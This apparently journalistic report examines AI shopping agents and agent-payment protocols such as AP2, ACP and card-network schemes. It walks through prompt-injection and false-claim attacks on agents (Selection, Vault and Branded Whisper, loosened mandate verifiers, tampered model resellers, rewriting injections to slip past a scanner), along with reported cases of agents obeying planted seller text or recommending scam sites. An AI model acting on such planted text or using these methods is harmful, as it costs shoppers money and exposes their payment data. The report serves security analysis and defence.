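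Web advert blockers offer little help, since a widely used blocking list matched only 4.5 per cent of the adverts. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that MCP results include a standard note on each advert, stating the advertiser, the reason for selection and the link's destination. The user's software could then show the note regardless of what the model wrote. But operators would have to fill in the note honestly, and they currently leave most adverts unlabelled.

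### False claims and injected orders

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses in their simulated market cheat. In some runs, these businesses added invented awards or customer praise, or frightening claims about competitors, to their descriptions. In others, they used prompt injection, in a basic form and in a stronger form that posed as an emergency.

The results varied greatly by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the stronger injection had some success against Gemini in the restaurant market. Injection often sent every payment to the dishonest business when the agent ran on GPT-4o or on GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-4B, two small models that anyone can download. False awards and invented popularity also increased the payments from the two small models. A business that chooses a cheap model for routine purchasing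 may therefore get one that is easier to cheat.

All of these models have since been replaced, but a more recent test shows that newer ones can still accept a bad offer. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026), nine models made 6,156 Christmas shopping trips and bought an obviously fake deal 37 per cent of the time. Only Claude Opus never bought it. If each model made the same number of attempts, the other eight bought it about 42 per cent of the time on average. A fake deal also contains no instruction for a filter to catch, and it seems to offer exactly what a shopping agent is looking for.

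Pouryousef and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers could buy ordinary advertising space and use it to show malicious text to agents browsing other people's sites. An agent that visits only well-known websites is still exposed to any malicious text that those sites' advertising systems let through.

The manipulation can happen before the agent visits a shop. Guo and colleagues describe resellers of access to well-known models who secretly add material to a customer's request before passing it on. Others alter a freely available model and publish the copy. When the researchers tried the reseller attack on Gemini 2.5, it recommended a gambling site in reply to a question about investments. They say they first found the method in underground markets, where people distributed altered models to send visitors to gambling sites. One demonstration doesn't establish how common the practice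 is, but it is a reason for businesses to be wary of unusually cheap access to an expensive model.

### The Russell & Bromley copycat shops

The British shoe brand Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026. The retailer Next bought it, and the brand's own website closed. Customers kept searching for it, so fraudsters set up copies of the site. In June, Ask Silver, a service that checks websites for scams, found that ChatGPT was showing some of the copies to people who asked for shopping advice, according to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI.

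This can happen even while a brand's own website is still open. Ask Silver also found ChatGPT using a fake version of the website of Dunelm, a homeware chain that is still trading, according to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026).

Fraudsters need to fool only the assistant, because the shopper has left the comparison to it. Someone using a search engine sees several addresses and may notice that one looks odd, but an assistant gives the shopper a finished recommendation in the same tone whether it is right or wrong. RUSI's commentary notes that people trust such recommendations even though the system has probably done little to earn that trust. Fraudsters can also easily copy much of what an assistant can read on the real shop's page. If an agent also makes the payment, the shopper may not see the fake site before the money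 leaves.

In September 2026 Podqi, which sells protection against counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands. Risky sites appeared in 15 per cent of Perplexity's answers, 8 per cent of ChatGPT's and 4 per cent of Gemini's (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). Of the answers with a risky site, 57 per cent recommended it, 34 per cent mentioned it without comment and 9 per cent warned against it. About 9 per cent of all answers contained a risky site, so roughly one answer in twenty recommended one.

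As well as fraudulent sites, Podqi counted suspected sellers of counterfeits and abandoned web addresses as "risky", according to Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*. The abandoned addresses are harmless until someone takes them over. Questions about regional shops and international delivery produced risky sites most often, in 16 per cent of answers. In some cases the chatbot invented a regional shop for a brand that had none. The overall share of answers with risky sites fell from 12 to 7 per cent between two rounds of questions in the same month, so a figure from one round can soon be out of date. Podqi wrote the questions itself, and its results do not show how many people followed the links or lost money.

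### Could agents protect buyers instead?

An AI agent could in principle be harder to exploit than its user because it doesn't get tired of comparing offers. It can question twenty sellers, read every return policy and ignore a countdown timer.

The best evidence for this comes from the simulated market. When Bansal and colleagues gave each agent the three businesses that best matched the customer's request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers. Even when the agents had to search for themselves, the leading models did better than a simple rule of picking the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. They asked about amenities such as parking or live music, which the rule could not take into account.

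Despite their supposed ability to keep searching, most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' gains fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. The GPT-5 result may understate the model's ability, because the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business it found, but customers were no better off for it. Longer lists of results also include more unsuitable sellers, and an agent that accepts the first offer can end up with one of them.

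Agents also sometimes miss the lowest price. In the mock shop, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest of several otherwise identical products in about 9 per cent of trials when the price difference was small. It made this mistake less often when the discount was larger.

Tests with real products are similarly mixed. For *Can you get a good deal using AI this Black Friday?*, the consumer organisation Which? asked assistants about air fryers. Perplexity supplied a working discount code that many shoppers would not have found. Another assistant overstated prices at two shops by £20, which could have put a buyer off the better deal. Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims, put 220 shopping questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, five times each, and found repeatable factual conflicts in 86 per cent of them, according to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots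 with your holiday shopping?* (2026). The company has an interest in that result. A disagreement over a laptop's weight may not affect the purchase, but an agent cannot compare offers reliably if it has the prices wrong.

These results don't show that people would do better, because Allouah and colleagues did not test human shoppers. They note that people also favour products at the top of a page and those with a shop's endorsement, and the agents' sensitivity to price was close to published estimates for people. Human shoppers may not all fall for the same trick, but thousands of users may rely on the same model, and a trick that works on it can affect every user who asks it a similar question.

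The strongest form of the argument, that agents could check sellers before paying, remains largely untested. Agents in the mock shop and the simulated market could not consult a company register or look up the age of a web address. They could only read what sellers had written or ask the sellers. Podqi's results suggest that current assistants can spot some bad shops, but ChatGPT gave a warning in only 24 per cent of its answers that contained a risky site.

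## Signed payment permissions and what they fail to prove

A bank or shop that receives an order from an AI agent cannot see what the user asked for or what the agent read before placing it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced on 16 September 2025, lets them check a mandate, a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats prompt injection as impossible to prevent and every agent as a potential attacker, and mandates are meant to limit the damage that a manipulated agent can do.

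The current version of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), 0.2, dates from April 2026 and added support for purchases made while the user is away. Google explains in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association known for passkeys, to keep the protocol independent of any one platform. The FIDO Alliance (2026) is now drawing on AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a related design from Mastercard, to write industry standards.

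### What a digital signature proves

To sign a document, software combines it with a secret key, a very large number that only the signer should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the document and that nobody has changed it since. AP2 also uses fingerprints, short codes computed from a document's full contents. The purchase record and the payment record both contain the fingerprint of the same cart, so the check fails if a thief attaches the payment approval to another cart.

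A signed mandate is evidence that the signer gave permission. It does not show that the mandate's contents are true, that the signer read them, or that the signer would have agreed if they had known all the facts.

AP2 lets a user sign a payment mandate with their own credential, such as one in a phone wallet. It also lets the company behind the agent sign the mandate after showing the user an approval screen. In the second case, the shop has only the company's word that the user agreed.

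### Five roles and two mandates

AP2 divides a purchase among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds products, fills the cart and makes the purchase.
- The merchant signs the cart and checks that the agent may buy what is in it.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment methods. It checks the agent's permission and then releases a payment token for the purchase.
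- The merchant payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart and processes the payment.
- The trusted surface is the screen on which the user approves. It has to be ordinary software without a language model.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires every check to run in ordinary code, even in roles that otherwise use a model. One company may fill several or all of the five roles, in which case it is largely checking itself.

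There are two kinds of mandate. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and the card network, if there is one. Because the two are separate, a bank doesn't need to learn what its customer bought. After the purchase, the merchant returns a signed Checkout Receipt and the processor returns a signed Payment Receipt. Each receipt records success or an error.

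Each mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate approves one finished cart or one exact payment. A user who is present sees the final cart and approves the closed mandates directly, though AP2's designers concede that an ordinary online checkout can often do the same job.

A user who wants to leave while the agent shops signs open mandates, which set conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to choose. The conditions can cover permitted shops, product numbers and quantities, a price range, a total budget, payment methods and dates. When the agent has found something, it signs closed mandates for that purchase with its own key. The merchant and the credential provider compare these with the user's conditions. An open mandate names the agent's key, so someone who copies the mandate cannot use it. A merchant that doubts whether it can meet the request can bring the user back.

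This arrangement partly addresses the risk of an agent splitting one large purchase into two. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again until it has received a signed rejection of its last attempt. But AP2 allows, rather than requires, the credential provider and the card network to refuse overlapping orders, so the protection depends heavily on the agent's own software following the rule.

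### Running shoes under $120

Suppose a user asks for road running shoes in size 9, under $120, and then goes to work. The agent has found three suitable pairs at two shops. A purchase under AP2 would leave these records:

| Record | Signed by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | User, through the trusted surface | One pair from a list of three product numbers; two permitted shops; the agent's key; an expiry time |
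| Open Payment Mandate | User, through the trusted surface | At most $119.99; the same two shops as payees; one card; a link to the open Checkout Mandate |
| Cart | Shop | One pair of model B in size 9, $118 with delivery |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | Agent | The cart's fingerprint |
| Closed Payment Mandate | Agent | $118 to this shop from this card; the same fingerprint |
| Payment Receipt | Payment processor | Payment accepted, with a reference |
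| Checkout Receipt | Shop | Order accepted, with an order number |

If the user had stayed, there would be no open mandates, and the closed ones would have the user's approval instead of the agent's signature.

The standard condition for goods is a list of product numbers, which the agent drew up from what it had read. Nobody checks the description "running shoes." Before the user leaves, the agent must state its interpretation of what to buy, and the user must approve it. The price limit is also open to error, because AP2's documentation defines the range in cents but gives an example in dollars. Confusing the two could make a limit a hundred times too high.

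Now suppose that model A, also on the list, costs $75 and would suit the user just as well. The seller of model B falsely states on its product page that model A is no longer available, so the agent orders model B. The merchant confirms that the product and shop are permitted and the quantity is right, and the credential provider confirms that the payment is below the limit and goes to a permitted payee. All the signatures are valid, but the user has paid $43 more than necessary.

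AP2's designers foresaw that a manipulated agent might choose badly, but they say the conditions keep the worst case "strictly bounded". That is true here, because the user cannot lose more than the limit and still gets usable shoes. A company whose purchasing agent has a budget of $20,000 a month gets the same kind of protection but could lose far more. If one of the two shops on the list is fake, the mandate permits payment to the fraudster.

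### The protocol of OpenAI and Stripe

OpenAI and Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) on 29 September 2025 as its joint stewards. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, ACP connects a chat application directly to a merchant's checkout and pays with Stripe's shared payment token, whereas AP2 adds signed permissions on top of other protocols. At launch, the token contained ACP's spending limits, and the merchant received no separate signed statement of what the user wanted.

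Merchants may well support both AP2 and ACP. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. The choice makes little difference to the shoe buyer, because neither protocol governs how the agent came to prefer model B. The main security studies of 2026 examined AP2, so they cannot show whether ACP is safer.

### Influence before anything is signed

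In January, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (*Whispers of Wealth*, 2026) tested the version of AP2 for users who are present. They built a shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it each time to find basketball shoes for outdoor use. In ten ordinary trials, the agent ranked the products sensibly. When the researchers hid instructions in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request.

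They also played a dishonest user who tried to get at other customers' data. This worked in two of ten trials, and in three more the agent made a partial attempt. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 51 per cent.

The ranking result is clearer, but it does not include a purchase. The user in this flow still has to approve the cart and might notice the wrong brand. Debi and colleagues used one task and one model, and they did not test a defence. They did show that the manipulation happens before the signatures, which then protect a choice that the seller has influenced.

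### Flaws in the software around the signatures

Other weaknesses exist whichever model the agent uses. Louck (2026) calls these structural in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, and in July reported 33 of them in three systems: 11 in CoralOS, which coordinates groups of agents; 8 in Fetch.ai's uAgents framework; and 14 in the sample code of AP2 version 0.2.

One AP2 flaw can let someone spend a single-use payment token twice. The software checks whether a token has been used and marks it as used a moment later, so two requests that arrive close enough together can both pass the check. In a test with two server processes, double spending occurred in 30 per cent of trials when the gap between checking and marking was 0.1 milliseconds, and in 57 per cent when it was 2 milliseconds. It never occurred with a single process. The mandate can be valid even when double spending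 occurs, because a signature on an order does not stop a payment system from charging for it twice.

Louck attributes three of the 14 flaws to the Python version of the sample code, because the version written in Go does not have them. Eight occur in both versions. Louck attributes the other three to the specification itself, which does not enforce some checks on email addresses, one-time codes and payees. Louck reports a 100 per cent success rate in every measurement of attacks on running systems, but most of those measurements come from CoralOS. Louck demonstrated only one of the AP2 flaws on a running system, where a merchant's server answered callers who had not identified themselves, and found the rest by reading the code.

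Louck turned the attacks into a benchmark, AIP-Bench, which determines whether an attack worked by checking plain facts, such as whether the attacker's account number appears in the payment request. It does not use a language model as the judge, because the model can be wrong or be manipulated by an injection itself.

Louck also built a defence, PCAT, a program that sits between agents and commerce services and inspects the traffic. It makes five checks:

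- Product and agent registries must sign their answers.
- Callers must prove that they control the identity and payment address they give.
- Login secrets should not appear in web addresses, and requests from unapproved websites fail.
- Checking a balance and deducting from it happen as one step, so that two requests cannot both spend the same money.
- Only registered callers may use sensitive tools, such as the one that issues payment credentials.

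In Louck's tests, PCAT stopped every attack it covered in four of the five structural classes, without blocking any of 10,000 harmless requests. It can only warn about secrets exposed in web addresses or logs, because the platform has to move them. It does not protect against misleading product descriptions, and it misses flaws in places its traffic does not pass through, such as files on a server. One of its checks requires registries to start signing their answers. Another requires a service to look up identities, without which PCAT only logs a suspicious payment address and lets the request through. Louck chose the attacks used in the tests, so outside attackers would be a harder test.

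### A permission broader than the request

The shoe buyer signed the right limit, but *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, August 2026) showed how the limit itself can go wrong. The paper catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 of AP2 across five ways of deploying it, such as a marketplace that acts on behalf of many small sellers.

In the main demonstration, a user asks for a camera for at most $50 and then leaves. One of several cooperating agents compares the proposed mandate with the user's request, but a software update has loosened its instructions so that it accepts deviations that seem justified. According to the merchant's catalogue, the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and the merchant's price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. The agents turn this into an open mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on who receives the money.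 The approval screen describes the difference as headroom for the checkout, and the user approves. The merchant later charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid.

This attack works only if three things fail and the user then approves a limit $30 above the one they gave. That approval is plausible, since people in Yan's experiment often approved actions that went beyond their request. Aviv and colleagues propose that ordinary code, not a model, should enforce the user's limit, and that text from a merchant should never justify raising it. The approval screen should show the exact maximum and flag a missing payee restriction. These measures are compatible with AP2 as it stands, but they depend on each company that builds an approval screen.

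Other demonstrations exploit shared infrastructure. In one, a competitor adds its own tool to a server that several shops and a credential provider use. The competitor learns the details of a live transaction, then gets the credential provider to act on its request. AP2 authenticates the signed records, but not who is behind each tool call.

Aviv and colleagues rate eight of the 48 threats as high-risk. They score each threat from 0 to 10 for technical severity and for how much the attack depends on agent behaviour, then average the two scores and multiply by 0.97 because the attacks have been demonstrated but are not known to have been used in crimes. Feeding the agent misleading material before it signs scores (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2, just above the high-risk threshold of 7.0. Reusing an old mandate is technically more severe but scores (8.9 + 4.0) / 2 × 0.97 = 6.3 in the simplest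 deployment, which counts as medium. The eight high-risk threats are therefore those most typical of agents, and a bank could reasonably prioritise its fixes differently.

### A false fact in place of an instruction

Developers can train a model to distrust commands on a product page, but the seller of model B gave false information rather than a command. In September, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) compared this kind of manipulation with two that use injected instructions, testing all three on AP2's sample code with small Gemini models. In each case, the user is honest and the seller is dishonest.

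| Attack | What the seller's text achieves | Model | Success rate | Response of the A-VIP defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | The agent looks up another customer's payment method | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 trials | Blocks |
| Branded Whisper | The signed cart differs from the listing, for example through a higher price or an extra item | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 trials | Blocks |
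| Selection Whisper | The agent chooses a dearer product because of a false claim | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% of 90 trials | Flags for approval |

AP2's samples use Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by default. The 73.3 per cent rate was measured on its successor, and the same attack succeeded in only 23.3 per cent of trials on the default model. The rates for Vault Whisper and Branded Whisper come from the last of three rounds in which the researchers improved the wording. Vault Whisper began at 32 per cent and Branded Whisper at 14, so the final rates reflect what a persistent attacker could achieve. Vault Whisper exposes a label such as the card brand and last four digits, not a full card number.

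False claims also misled models that reject most injected instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed an injected instruction in 7 of 90 trials but acted on a false claim in 9 of 32, though the two sets of tasks were not identical. Larger models were not reliably safer. Among 17 Google models, Selection Whisper worked in 23.3 to 73.3 per cent of trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a premium model, was near the top of that range at 67.1 per cent. The attack worked in 41.1 per cent of trials with GPT-5.5 but only 1.2 per cent with Claude Opus 5, which checked availability with the merchant, declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand or suggested something else. Models can evidently learn to verify sellers' claims.

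Being present to approve the cart does little to protect the user here. The screen shows a real product at its real price, but not that a cheaper pair was still for sale.

### What A-VIP can block

Louck and colleagues designed A-VIP to compare signed records with one another rather than assess whether a seller's text is honest. Against Vault Whisper, it stops the agent from choosing the customer. The agent can request only a payment token for the current session, and the token works once, for one cart and one merchant. Against Branded Whisper, it saves a copy of the listing when the agent reads it and rejects any cart with an item, price or payee that was not in the listing. These checks blocked the forged lookups and carts without rejecting a legitimate purchase.

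They also accepted all 68 carts from successful Selection Whisper attacks, correctly, because those carts matched their listings. A-VIP has a separate rule for this attack, which requires the user to confirm the purchase if they set no budget and the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest product that meets the request. The rule flagged all 68 carts. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate purchases in which a user without a budget wanted the more expensive product, but none of the 8 in which the user had stated a budget.

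The shoe buyer stated a budget, and the $118 pair falls within it, so under this rule the purchase would go through without a prompt. Louck and colleagues argue that a budget removes needless prompts without weakening the protection, but this can be true only if the budget is close to the price of the product the user would otherwise have got. The paper is not entirely consistent, since it also describes sending purchases under a generous budget to the user for confirmation, which would bring back the interruptions. The rule also misses a manipulated choice that is the cheapest option, and it relies on users to read the prompt.

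A-VIP includes a text scanner as a secondary layer, but the researchers didn't rely on it because it makes too many errors. In a demanding test, the scanner wrongly flagged 12 per cent of harmless cases. When language models were given its verdicts and rewrote the attack text, they got 79 per cent of the Branded Whisper instructions past it.

AP2's existing conditions could block some manipulated carts. When the researchers applied them to manipulated carts from 27 models, a list of permitted payees stopped all 634 redirected payments and a tight price limit stopped all 534 inflated prices. The limit let through 597 carts with an added item because the total had not changed. AP2's sample agent for absent users fills in these conditions, but its sample agent for users who are present leaves them empty.

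### From sample code to real purchases

None of these studies attacked a live AP2 payment service. Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because they couldn't find a complete public deployment. Nobody yet knows how often such attacks succeed against real shops and wallets.

Some of these results apply less well to other systems. Vault Whisper works only if the wallet hands over payment details for whatever email address the agent supplies. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that a basic access check would stop the leak, and a competent bank would have one. The 90 per cent figure therefore mostly reflects the sample code, as do most of the 14 structural flaws. Both still matter to companies that build on that code. Louck attributes some of the flaws to the specification, and any faithful implementation could inherit those.

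Selection Whisper depends much less on AP2's code, because it needs only an agent that reads a seller's text and chooses for the user. It worked in 30 of 30 trials on uAgents and 29 of 30 on CoralOS, and never in the comparison trials without the false claim. The researchers also tried it on Google's consumer assistant, a finished product. The assistant ignored the claim in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat, but recommended the more expensive product in all twelve trials when it fetched the claim from a web page. Three other versions of the claim, tried 12 times each, worked 7, 11 and 12 times. The attack also worked on the premium version of the assistant in 11 of 13 trials, although in one of the two failures the assistant correctly identified the text as a test of prompt injection.

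Still, the test measured recommendations, not purchases, and its page offered only two products. An agent that compares several shops might find model A on sale elsewhere. The outcome also depends heavily on the AI model, and both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 already have successors. But the Google results give no reason to assume that a newer or more capable model will resist, so a business would have to test the one it uses.

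Louck and colleagues reported the Vault Whisper leak to Google's bug bounty programme. Google accepted it as a bug of moderate severity and assigned an engineer, but the repair depends on a fix in other software. The leak still worked on the sample code when the researchers finished their paper, after the usual 90-day disclosure period had passed. They reported the attacks based on false facts separately, and Google was still reviewing those. Its decision will show whether it considers a validly signed purchase of the wrong shoes a defect in AP2 or a risk that users accept when they set a limit.

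## Controls at card networks, banks and payment processors

A valid mandate does not oblige anyone to let a payment through. The bank, the card network and the payment processor can still stop a particular charge, and for purchases by AI agents they rely mainly on five controls:

- A scoped token is a substitute for card details that works only within set limits, such as one merchant, one amount or one day. A virtual card can do the same job with an ordinary-looking card number.
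- A spending limit caps what an agent can spend per purchase, day or month.
- Agent identification, or "know your agent", establishes which registered agent is making a request.
- Fraud scoring uses past patterns to estimate how likely a payment is to be fraudulent.
- A hold delays a payment so that someone has time to stop it.

Suppose a user asks an agent for running shoes in size 9. The agent picks a shop, and the user's digital wallet issues a token that works only at that shop, for up to $120, within 24 hours. A thief could copy the token and try to take $115 through another merchant account. The shop could be a copy of a real brand's website that takes $89 and sends nothing. Or the shop could be genuine and charge $110, but the agent could have ordered size 7.

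| Control | Thief | Fake shop the agent chose | Wrong size from the right shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoped token | Stops the charge, because the token works only at the chosen shop | Lets it through, because this is the chosen shop | Lets it through |
| Spending limit | Would cap the loss at $120 if the merchant check failed | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| Agent identification | Stops it if the thief has to sign as the agent and cannot | Lets it through, because the agent is genuine | Lets it through |
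| Fraud scoring | May stop it | May stop it if the shop is new or has drawn complaints | Very unlikely to stop it |
| Hold | May give the user time to notice | Helps if someone reports the shop in time | Helps if the user reads the order confirmation in time |

Payment tokens are a firm barrier only to thieves. A token's limits are based on the shop the agent chooses, so if the agent chooses a bad shop, the token still permits the payment. If the agent orders the wrong size, there is no fraud to detect. American Express has promised to cover errors by agents that use its tools, according to American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*. With other cards, the buyer depends on the shop's return policy and the ordinary dispute rules.

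### Scoped tokens and virtual cards

Stripe's version is the shared payment token, which the Agentic Commerce Protocol uses. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes it as a limited reference to a payment method stored in the agent's Stripe account, and lists it as a private preview. Stripe tells merchants that each token belongs to one seller and never contains the real card number. According to Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object*, a token stops working when the seller charges the full amount or closes it, when it expires, or when the issuer revokes it.

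Most shops do not accept such tokens yet. At these shops, the agent can pay with a virtual card from Link, Stripe's digital wallet. The agent requests a specific purchase, the user approves it in Link, and the agent receives a card number that works once, as Stripe's *Link Agent Wallet* explains. A criminal who later steals the number from the shop's records cannot use it. Virtual cards are the default method for ordinary card forms, according to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*.

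Visa and Mastercard also issue tokens for agents, but these can be much broader. Stripe obtains one when a customer authorises an agent, and the agent can use it with any seller that accepts agent payments and that card network, according to American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*. This is convenient for someone whose agent books a flight, a hotel and a train, but the token no longer limits payments to one shop, so safety depends more on the network's checks and any other limits the user has set. Mastercard ties each token to a particular agent and adds limits per session and per merchant, according to Eco, a stablecoin company.

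### Spending limits

A spending limit works even when every other control has failed, because it does not require anyone to recognise the fraud. But it does little to establish whether a purchase is a good one. An Amex executive gave American Banker the example of a rule that lets the agent buy a product if it costs less than $300. A fake shop charging $299 would meet that rule.

As with split purchases, a limit on each token does not limit the agent's total spending, so the wallet needs a separate cap on the total. Link avoids this problem for now because the user has to approve every request. Stripe plans to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent may act without asking, according to its *Giving agents the ability to pay*. The size of the total cap will matter much more once agents can spend without approval.

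Businesses find it harder to choose a limit. The lamp firm may need its agent to pay $3,000 for stock, but a single limit of $3,000 would also let through a forged invoice for $2,900. The firm would do better with separate credentials, one for the known stock supplier and one with a low daily cap for adverts. Neither would be able to pay a new supplier without the owner's approval.

### Know your agent

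Shops have spent years blocking automated visitors, many of which test stolen cards or copy prices. A shop that wants to sell to AI agents needs a way to tell which automated visitors to let in. Visa (2025) developed its Trusted Agent Protocol for this purpose with Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, and published it on 14 October 2025.

The agent signs its request with the same kind of digital signature that AP2 uses for mandates. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the shop's software reassembles the signed text from parts of the request and checks the signature against it. VentureBeat reports that the shop or its infrastructure provider also compares the signature with Visa's registry of approved agents. Further signatures can help the shop recognise the customer and handle the payment.

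This check stops bots that falsely claim to be a well-known shopping agent. Visa's guide overstates what this proves when it says the check confirms a "trustworthy source", because a prompt injection may have misled the agent since Visa approved it.

Mastercard's Agent Pay programme likewise requires agents to register and pass verification before they can pay, according to the company's April 2025 launch announcement. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, welcomes both schemes but points out that registration with a card network does not provide portable, legally recognised proof of whom the agent represents and what that person has authorised. Birch adds that if the chain of authority begins with a shell company, the agent's credential may be properly signed but identifies nobody.

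In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, also regards the question of who is behind an agent as unresolved. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, asks whether a central body should require agents to have an identity, much as existing rules require banks to know their customers. Such a rule would make agents easier to trace, but it could create difficulties for people who run their own open-source agents.

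Identification also works only where somebody checks it. An agent that types a virtual card number into an ordinary form does not have to present a signature, and a fake shop has no reason to turn away a paying agent. The Green Sheet, a payments industry trade magazine, reports that companies are investing heavily in verifying agents but paying much less attention to verifying sellers. It says PayPal automatically enrolled millions of existing merchants for sales through AI services and treated their PayPal membership as a sign of legitimacy. That is a reasonable first check, but membership shows only that a merchant passed PayPal's checks when it joined and has not lost its account since.

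### What is live in late 2026

All four global card networks have launched frameworks for agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. But a launch does not mean that a framework is handling everyday purchases, so the companies' announcements need careful reading.

Visa (2026) reported on 2 July that AI agents had made real purchases in Europe from independent merchants, including the travel company lastminute.com and the retailer Frasers. Thirty-one card issuers took part. The announcement gives no figures for purchases, failed payments or fraud, and lastminute.com's chief executive called the work a pilot in its "early days".

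*Europe is Building the Foundations for Trusted Agentic Commerce* (van de Walle, 2026) reports that Mastercard had enabled all its European card issuers for Agent Pay at network level by June. The banks made their test purchases on Priceless.com, which Mastercard owns. These purchases show that messages pass correctly between the companies, but they do not test how the system handles dishonest shops. In the United States, Mastercard planned to reach all its cardholders by the 2025 holiday season, according to PaymentsJournal, and Eco reports that it finished in November.

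Consumers may be adopting shopping agents faster than these programmes are developing. According to Birch, Meta said in October that 10 million people in the US had downloaded its Muse agent in 40 days, that shopping was its most common use and that the average purchase exceeded $200. That average is well above the price of the eggs and running shoes people tend to use as examples. The figures don't include the number of purchases, so nobody outside Meta can work out total spending.

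### Why fraud scoring misreads agents

When someone pays online, the bank or processor gives the payment a fraud-risk score based on details such as the amount, the device, the location and the customer's past purchases. Some systems also use behaviour on the page, such as how quickly someone types or moves the mouse. Visa analyses more than 200 billion transactions a year and up to 500 pieces of data in each, according to its *Security and Trust*. If the score is too high, the system declines the payment or asks the customer for further proof.

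A legitimate agent can look suspicious on nearly all of these measures. It may connect from a data centre, fill in the form in a second and never move a mouse. It may visit twenty shops in two minutes at three in the morning because its user asked it to wait for a price to drop. Criminals who use software to test stolen cards leave much the same traces. Visa's *From bot to buyer* acknowledges that agents often show the patterns that older fraud systems are set to block.

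Banks may also mistake a thief for an honest customer. A thief who uses someone else's account with a popular agent may look exactly like the agent's honest users, because the agent does the typing for all of them. The bank then loses clues that might have exposed the thief, such as an unfamiliar device or an odd path through the online shop.

Even a small rate of false alarms matters because fraud is rare. Take 1,000,000 payments, of which 0.1 per cent are fraudulent, and a system that detects 95 per cent of frauds and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of honest payments. These are illustrative numbers:

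| | Payments | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Honest | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 | 989,060 |

Although the system is right about 99 per cent of the time, it blocks more than ten honest payments for each fraudulent one. To block no more honest payments than fraudulent ones, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to just under 0.1 per cent.

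Now suppose that agents make 5 per cent of the payments, with the same share of fraud, and the system wrongly blocks 30 per cent of agents' honest payments because they look like the work of bots. It would block about 15,000 honest payments by agents and 9,500 by people. The overall false-alarm rate would still be below 2.5 per cent, so a bank could easily miss that agents had become almost unusable at some shops. Banks therefore need to measure errors for agents separately.

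Better information can reduce these errors. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), Stripe sends sellers risk signals with its tokens, which help them tell genuine buying agents from untrustworthy bots. A valid signature under Visa's protocol could serve a similar purpose if the system treats it as one signal among many. If a signature guaranteed approval, a thief who took over one registered agent could use it to get fraudulent payments approved.

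The bank can also ask the user to confirm a suspicious payment instead of declining it. Visa's European purchases all used passkeys, which let a person confirm a payment with the fingerprint or face check on their phone. If the bank asked about every suspicious payment in the million payments above, users would get one prompt per 91 payments. A household whose agent buys ten things a month would get one about every nine months, and a company whose agent makes fifty purchases a day would get one about every other day. Like other approval prompts, these would stop payments by a thief more often than payments to a fake shop.

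### Holds and cooling-off delays

A delay is most useful for push payments, which are hard to recover once they arrive. Since October 2024, British regulations have allowed banks to delay a transfer for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A business can also impose its own delay, for example by making its agent wait a day before the first payment to any new supplier, so that staff have time to check the invoice by phoning the real supplier.

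Card payments often include a delay already, because many shops reserve the money when the customer orders and collect it when they ship. The user who got size 7 might correct the order before then. But a fake shop can outlast a 24-hour hold by announcing that delivery takes two weeks, because the buyer will still have no reason to complain when the hold ends.

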